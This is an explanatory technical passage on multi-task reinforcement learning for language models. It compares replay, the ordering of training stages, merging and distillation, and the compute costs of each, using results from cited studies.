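The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which includes some prompts from earlier tasks in the new training stage. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of replay on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The replayed data included locating objects, scored by box overlap, and reading text in images, trained by imitation. The LISA benchmark measures how well the model outlines objects, and MathVerse measures visual mathematics.

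| Training | LISA | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 40.7 |
| Equal sampling from all sources | 65.2 | 36.1 |
| Equal sampling and a drift penalty | 65.1 | 34.0 |
| A smaller replay set | 64.8 | 37.6 |
| Replay with changing weights (RECAP) | 67.2 | 40.8 |

Reasoning training alone lowered the model's LISA score by 7.5 points. Equal sampling prevented this drop, but the model then gained about a third less on MathVerse, perhaps because each batch contained fewer reasoning questions. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not improve the LISA score further and lowered the MathVerse score by another two points. The penalty applies only to responses to the current prompts, so it may do little to protect skills that those prompts don't require.

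RECAP, a method by Phan and colleagues, seems to avoid this trade-off. It weights each objective in proportion to exp((c + i)/5), where c is the objective's average loss in an earlier window of training divided by its average loss in the latest one, and i measures how much the loss fluctuates.

These weights are close to equal. After about 100 steps, c is near 1 for many objectives, while i ranges from about 0 for format to 0.3 for reasoning accuracy, so the reasoning weight is only exp(0.06), or 1.06, times the format weight. Early in training, when c can reach about 3, the ratio could be closer to 1.5. A 6% difference in weight seems too small to add almost five points on MathVerse, so the early weights or chance variation may explain much of the gain.

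*DeepSeek-R1* uses a form of replay at a larger scale. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, between the two reinforcement learning stages the developers fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. The second stage combined preference rewards with verifiable ones, so it continued to reward correct reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers first built up reasoning skills with rule-based rewards alone because those skills are fragile early on. This is plausible, but the recipe alone does not show that the opposite order would fail.

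### Predicting a good order

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose using measurements to choose the order of tasks. They train the model on each task alone and record how the logarithm of accuracy changes on the others. They assume that a task reaches the same accuracy whenever its stage comes, and that each later task multiplies that accuracy by a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, training should start with the tasks that lose the least accuracy from later training and end with those that lose the most.

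This calculation can be tried on the results of Lanchantin and colleagues. Chat training alone lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0, multiplying it by 0.74, and maths training alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 36.2, multiplying it by 1.13.

| Order | MATH500, predicted | MATH500, actual | AlpacaEval, predicted | AlpacaEval, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, then maths | 58.7 | 54.7 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
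| Maths, then chat | 43.3 | 33.3 | 62.8 | 78.8 |

The calculation correctly predicts that putting maths first gives worse results. It does not predict the high chat score in the second row, probably because that chat stage had far more data than the run used for the prediction.

The prediction method fails on Yin and colleagues' experiments. Maths training raised AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 29.9, a factor of 7, so the predicted score for chat followed by maths is 426%. Their starting model had not learned to respond to instructions. Almost any training fixed that, but the resulting gain could occur only once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can exceed 100%. The method is therefore better suited to models that already follow instructions.

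In their own experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. The first three tasks had binary rewards. For creative writing, a judge model compared responses and marked each as preferred, tied or dispreferred. The predicted best order was programming, mathematics, general questions, then creative writing.

Staged training in this order scored 6.2% higher than joint training on average. On general questions, for example, staged training scored 52.2% and joint training 48.8%. Both schedules used the same data, so this is stronger evidence for staging than the two-point gain in MedCCO or the doubled training in Yin and colleagues' runs. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward type, because staging also separates tasks whose rewards are all two-valued.

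Li and colleagues suggest that entropy, the variety in the model's output, helps explain the order of the stages. Training on maths and programming reduced entropy, while training on writing increased it. If writing came first, the later stages could remove some of the variety it had added.

The best order of training stages depends on the model. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained on preferences before checkable instructions, and the reverse order gave much worse results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put instructions first. With its different reward model, preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following, but instruction training still lowered preference scores. Training on instructions first let the later preference stage recover those scores.

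Yang and colleagues also combine staged and joint training. After the instruction stage, they train on multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output together, because these tasks have similar response lengths and mixing them lowered none of the benchmarks they tracked. They keep long documents in a separate stage, because adding other tasks to that stage harmed unrelated skills.

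### Specialists and distillation

A team can also train specialist models separately and then combine them. Merging their parameters without further training takes the least compute. In Li and colleagues' experiment, staged training outscored merging by 12.4% on average. Merging scored slightly higher than joint training on general questions (49.8% against 48.8%) and came close to staged training on programming.

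*Nemotron-Cascade 2* instead uses distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate others, the teachers. The student writes a response, and the teacher for that kind of prompt rates every token. The advantage of token t is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. As the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, the advantages shrink towards zero.

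Distillation removes the difference in form between exact-match and graded rewards, because those rewards train the teachers, while the student receives the same kind of signal on every prompt. Update sizes can still differ, since tasks on which the student and teacher disagree more produce larger advantages. The student also has to learn all the teachers' behaviors with one set of parameters.

Yang and colleagues use three teachers, all models taken from their own training. The maths teacher is the model before any reinforcement learning, which lets the student recover maths skills that later stages had weakened. The second teacher had preference training, and the third had completed the instruction and mixed-task stages. The teachers are easier for the student to imitate because they all come from the same original model and use the same vocabulary.

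On ArenaHard's difficult prompts, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of preference training reached 80.7. On creative writing, the two methods scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teachers, one of which had already learned from preferences. It also does not show how well a jointly trained model would do with the same total computation.

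The finished model kept its early skills well. It scored about 83% on IFBench, another instruction-following test, after the first reinforcement learning stage and 82.9% after the last. Distillation probably helped. The order of the stages may have helped too, as may the preference stage, which lasted only about 30 steps and penalized drift.

### What each schedule costs

Joint training needs only one run and no decision about order, but every task has to share the same learning rate, response limit and sampling temperature. It can also waste time when tasks differ in response length or checking time. In the programming stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, checking one batch takes 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. Multiple-choice answers in the same batch would take almost no time to check, but the update would have to wait until the programs had been checked.

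Training in stages does not necessarily take more computation per prompt than mixed training. Yin and colleagues report that, on eight GPUs, training took 2.6 hours for 5,000 maths prompts with a verifier and 3.3 hours for 5,000 chat prompts. A mixed run with 5,000 prompts took 3.2 hours. The extra work in staging comes from testing for forgetting after each stage and searching for a good order of tasks. The number of possible orders grows from two for two tasks to 24 for four. *Omni-Thinker* replaces that search with one trial run for each task.

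Training specialists takes a full run for each task, though a team with enough hardware can do the runs at the same time. Distillation then adds another run, in which the teachers process every response. Distillation can still save money when the original reward is expensive to compute. In the preference stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a 235-billion-parameter model compares every pair among 16 responses, or 120 comparisons per prompt and 15,360 per training step. During distillation, the teacher only computes the probabilities of the tokens that the student wrote.

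A team can also deploy the specialists without merging them. This avoids interference between them, but two models of equal size need twice the memory of one, and the system has to route each question to one of them. Routing is easy for a multiple-choice exam and harder for a conversation in which a user asks for a diagnosis and then an explanation.
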